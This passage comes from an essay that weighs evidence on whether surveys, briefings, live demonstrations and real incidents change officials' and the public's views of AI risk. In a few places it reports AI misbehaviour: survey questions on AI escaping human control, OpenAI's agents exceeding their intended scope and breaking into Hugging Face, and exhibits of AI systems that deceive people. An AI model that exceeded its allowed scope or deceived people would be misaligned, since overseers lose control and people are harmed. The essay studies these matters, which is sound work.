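Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people with experience in US national security answered more than 70 questions about AI in a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals, and 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government. The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

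*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. Respondents worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about loss of control. When they ranked threats to the United States, 72 per cent put such misuse in their top three, while 39 per cent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

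The most quoted result is that 61 per cent rated the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050, at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both of the questions behind the figure. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for the actual and the acceptable risk, so their estimate could have been slightly below their limit, while the other 25 or so clearly thought the risk was too high.

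IST's publicity made some of the findings sound firmer than they were. The press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), misreported the median probability of loss of control, 33 per cent, as the share of respondents who expected it. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years, which a median of 33 per cent doesn't support. A member of Congress who heard only the launch would have got an exaggerated idea of what officials believe.

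A single round of answers can't show whether any of these views were new. Someone who answered 33 per cent in June may have thought 10 per cent in March and raised their estimate because of Mythos, or may have thought 33 per cent since 2023. Comparing people who replied in May with people who replied in July wouldn't solve this, because IST recruited partly through participants' suggestions, and the later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones.

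The only evidence of change is what respondents remembered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that several said their forecasts had shortened in recent months and that they felt less confident about control than before. The press release uses "many" instead of "several". Neither gives a number, and people often misremember what they used to think.

The sample probably leans towards people who already took AI seriously. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and paid $150 to each person who finished the survey, and 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. But several respondents complained that the government depends on AI companies' expertise, so they weren't simply repeating what the companies tell them. One wrote that policymakers were "poorly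 equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Cybersecurity Dive highlighted this fear of industry influence in its summary of the survey.

The survey would be much more useful if IST put the same questions to the same people again. One question is especially relevant to the events of July. Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, were asked how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how people had built the system. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their intended scope in a very similar way. A second round would also reflect everything else that happened in between, including Amodei's essay and the elections, but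 it would at least show which individuals had changed their answers.

### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran the only true experiment on lawmakers and AI among these studies. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislators' offices, nearly all of those in the United States, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got basic background about the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021.

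The stories were about real events and rivalries. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error and another about growing competition between the United States and China.

Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised this engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The difference was too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were about as interested in ethics as in competition. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy.

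Because the emails were assigned at random, their content must have caused the extra clicks. Offices that received a story were, on average, no more worried about AI beforehand than offices that received the background note. None of the other studies can rule out prior worry as an explanation.

But a click shows curiosity, and legislators can be curious about something without believing that it is dangerous. The person who clicked may have been an assistant. The percentages are also relative to the control group. If 60 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 per cent increase would mean about 80 responding to a story and 920 ignoring it.

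People can become curious about an issue and then support action on it less. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The result may not carry over to AI, because childcare is a familiar subject and legislators probably already had opinions about it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a story that gets a legislator's attention has also gained her support.

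The experiment tested examples of present harm and foreign competition when few legislators had used a chatbot, so it does not show how they would respond now to a warning about loss of control.

### One in three, or one in two

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of AI far more capable than people, says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. Its main campaign is in Britain, where about three staff members meet parliamentarians, explain the risk of human extinction from AI and ask them to sign a public statement.

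*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met early in its campaign supported it. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted by lgonza. The post puts the conversion rate at about 48.5 per cent, counting only politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before they had a meeting. It discloses a conflict of interest, because its two writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

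On these numbers, many signatories seem not to have needed persuading in person. If there were about 160 meetings, all with people who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5 per cent would yield about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would then have signed by email or before their meeting began. They may already have agreed with the statement and only needed to be asked.

The same could be true of many who signed after a meeting. ControlAI's adviser first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, though cold emails later worked better than expected. Even with cold emails, the people who accept an invitation to hear about extinction are unlikely to be typical of Parliament. The conversion rate leaves out everyone who declined or never replied, so it may overstate how persuasive the meetings would be to other parliamentarians.

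ControlAI would need a comparison group to show what its briefings add. It could, for example, take 200 parliamentarians who had agreed to a meeting, brief a random half this spring and the rest in the autumn, and ask both halves to sign the statement in the summer. If 45 per cent of the first half signed and 30 per cent of the second, the briefing would account for about 15 percentage points. Without such a comparison, the briefings could account for anything from almost none to nearly all of the 48.5 per cent.

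A politician who thought extinction far-fetched but wanted regulation could sign the statement without much discomfort. In the first sentence, signatories acknowledge only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they agree. They then credit specialised AI with helping growth, innovation and public services. They do make one strong claim of their own, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", before asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

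*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a post about the campaign, argues that a public stance is "a tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. This is partly right, since anyone can check the list and a signatory risks some mockery from colleagues. But a signature is still a public statement, and it doesn't show what the signatory thought before the meeting.

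Some supporters who signed have also acted in Parliament. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and a cross-party group of colleagues proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

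Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This helps explain why the government still had no bill on frontier AI when more than 100 parliamentarians had called for binding regulation. Even if ControlAI's campaign is very persuasive, it has been persuading people who can't introduce government legislation.

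The campaign has reported much less success in the United States so far. In about nine months it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza gives no conversion rate for them. Canada looks more promising. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group's work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. ControlAI staff testified at the hearings, which gave the campaign another audience but don't show what the legislators concluded.

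### Live demonstrations in Congress

Several groups have tried showing lawmakers what AI systems can do instead of telling them:

- In January 2024 about 100 lawmakers, staff members and others tested the safeguards of popular chatbots at a private event, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024).
- In February 2025 university teams brought live demonstrations to a House office building, as described in Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. One team's exhibits, listed in MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*, covered automated telephone fraud and AI systems that deceive people.
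- On 22 April 2026, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, a government-funded counterterrorism centre called NCITE let House members try models without their usual safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee helped to host the session, which was open to every member of the House.
- In September 2026, shortly before the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, NCITE held another demonstration for members and staff, which NCITE (2026) described as firsthand experience of how terrorists exploit such models.

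The organisers publicised whom they invited and what they showed, but none of these accounts reports a survey of the audience before and after. Politico called the April session "chilling", but that was a reporter's impression. Nobody appears to have compared the later votes or bills of members who attended with those of similar members who didn't. Even that comparison would be unreliable, because members chose whether to attend.

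A demonstration of this kind can also mislead an honest audience. A lawmaker who watches a model answer a dangerous question can see that it didn't refuse, but she usually can't tell whether the answer is correct or would help an attacker more than an ordinary web search. The practitioners in IST's survey also disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker. Many accepted that AI can design pathogens but thought growing and spreading them was much harder. A demonstration would be more informative if it showed some of the model's failures and included an expert's assessment of the answer.

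Closed briefings are even harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies briefed the same committee's staff in April. Garbarino, the committee's chairman, had already asked Amodei to testify after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign the previous autumn, so the committee was interested in AI-enabled hacking before it heard about Mythos.

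### A book talk at Harvard

The best before-and-after figures come from members of the public. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

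The two men reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). They matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, an increase of about 11 people. The survey also asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

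How much they already knew about the subject made a large difference:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If politicians respond in the same way, a first briefing will change far more minds than a fifth. Who gives the first one may also matter a great deal, because newcomers have little to compare it with. But the groups are small, and the 20 per cent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people.

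The study had no control group, but other news is unlikely to explain the change because the two surveys were only about an hour apart. Politeness and social pressure are more plausible explanations, since people had just listened to a speaker they had chosen to hear and were then asked whether he was right. Forty people who filled in the first survey could not be matched to a second one, and they may have been less impressed. Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. The paper acknowledges most of these problems.

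The audience wasn't much like a legislature either. Before anyone spoke, its median answer was already between 40 and 60 per cent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so there is no evidence of how long the new opinions lasted.

### Warnings from executives, then a real incident

A test of campaign messages in summer 2026 bears more directly on whether hype or incidents persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

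In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect, and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

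The result fits Birkland's view that events move people, and it counts against the idea that company heads can easily frighten the public into taking AI risk seriously. It also suggests that an incident does little by itself, since these voters became alarmed when someone told them a clear story about one, weeks after it had been in the news.

The evidence is weak, however. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and it didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The researchers were looking for a message that would build support for safeguards, so they had a reason to favour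 a positive result.

In the first round, participants supported six specific safeguards, including federal testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Making catastrophe believable may therefore matter less for voters' support than campaigners assume. Similarly, among the local officials surveyed before and after ChatGPT's release, support for regulation in general rose sharply, but support for particular policies hardly changed.

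### The missing trial

A better study would randomly assign officials to a live demonstration, a written argument or neither. Researchers have run similar experiments on other subjects, so politicians will evidently accept random assignment. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state in person, each on four bills picked at random from 16 real ones, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. This let him test whether a briefing changed legislators' positions on a bill, the question behind *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018).

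For AI, the researchers would first invite state legislators and senior staff to a briefing, and assign them to one of three groups only after they had accepted. All three groups would then consist of people willing to attend, which would remove the selection problem in ControlAI's figures. The third group would get its briefing after the study ended. Colleagues talk to each other, so everyone in the same office should be in the same group.

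The demonstration and the written argument should contain the same facts, including the system's failures, so that any difference in their effect comes from seeing the demonstration. The researchers could also vary who vouches for those facts. If a company and an outside tester have both published the same finding, half of the officials could hear it from the company and half from the tester, without anyone being deceived. The result would show whether independent checking makes officials more likely to believe a claim, which is one of the main questions in the dispute about hype and which no existing study tests.

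Everyone would answer the same questions before the briefing, a week after it and six months after it. An organisation with no visible link to the briefers should run the survey, so that people feel less pressure to be polite. The questions should cover misuse and loss of control separately, as well as whether the country ought to build such systems faster. AlphaGo seems to have made Chinese politicians want the technology more, and a survey only about danger would have missed that.

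Legislators can say they take AI risk seriously without acting on it, so the trial also needs to record what they do. Public records show who sponsored a bill, asked about AI at a hearing or sought money for testing. The researchers should decide in advance which actions count, and should include bills that loosen the rules as well as bills that tighten them. They could also offer every office a second hour-long briefing, on a different AI topic, that the legislator would have to attend personally, and record who accepts.

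The main obstacle is recruiting enough officials. If estimates vary about as much as they did among IST's practitioners, detecting an average shift of ten percentage points would take roughly 160 officials in each group, assuming the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Detecting a change in actions would take many more, because actions are rarer. Suppose 10 per cent of the third group sponsored an AI bill within six months, and the demonstration raised that to 15 per cent. Detecting the difference would take nearly 700 people per group, or over 2,000 altogether, more than a quarter of all the state legislators in the country. Zelizer's method would reduce the number, because each official could get demonstrations on some AI topics and not others. But someone who becomes alarmed about hacking may also start to worry about loss of control,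 which would make the comparison less reliable.

If an incident like the one at Hugging Face happened during the trial, it would reach all three groups, so the comparison between them would still be fair. The researchers could also see whether people who had watched a demonstration reacted differently to the news. But they couldn't randomly assign the incident itself. They also couldn't run the trial on presidents, prime ministers or the heads of AI companies, because there are too few of them and they are unlikely to agree.
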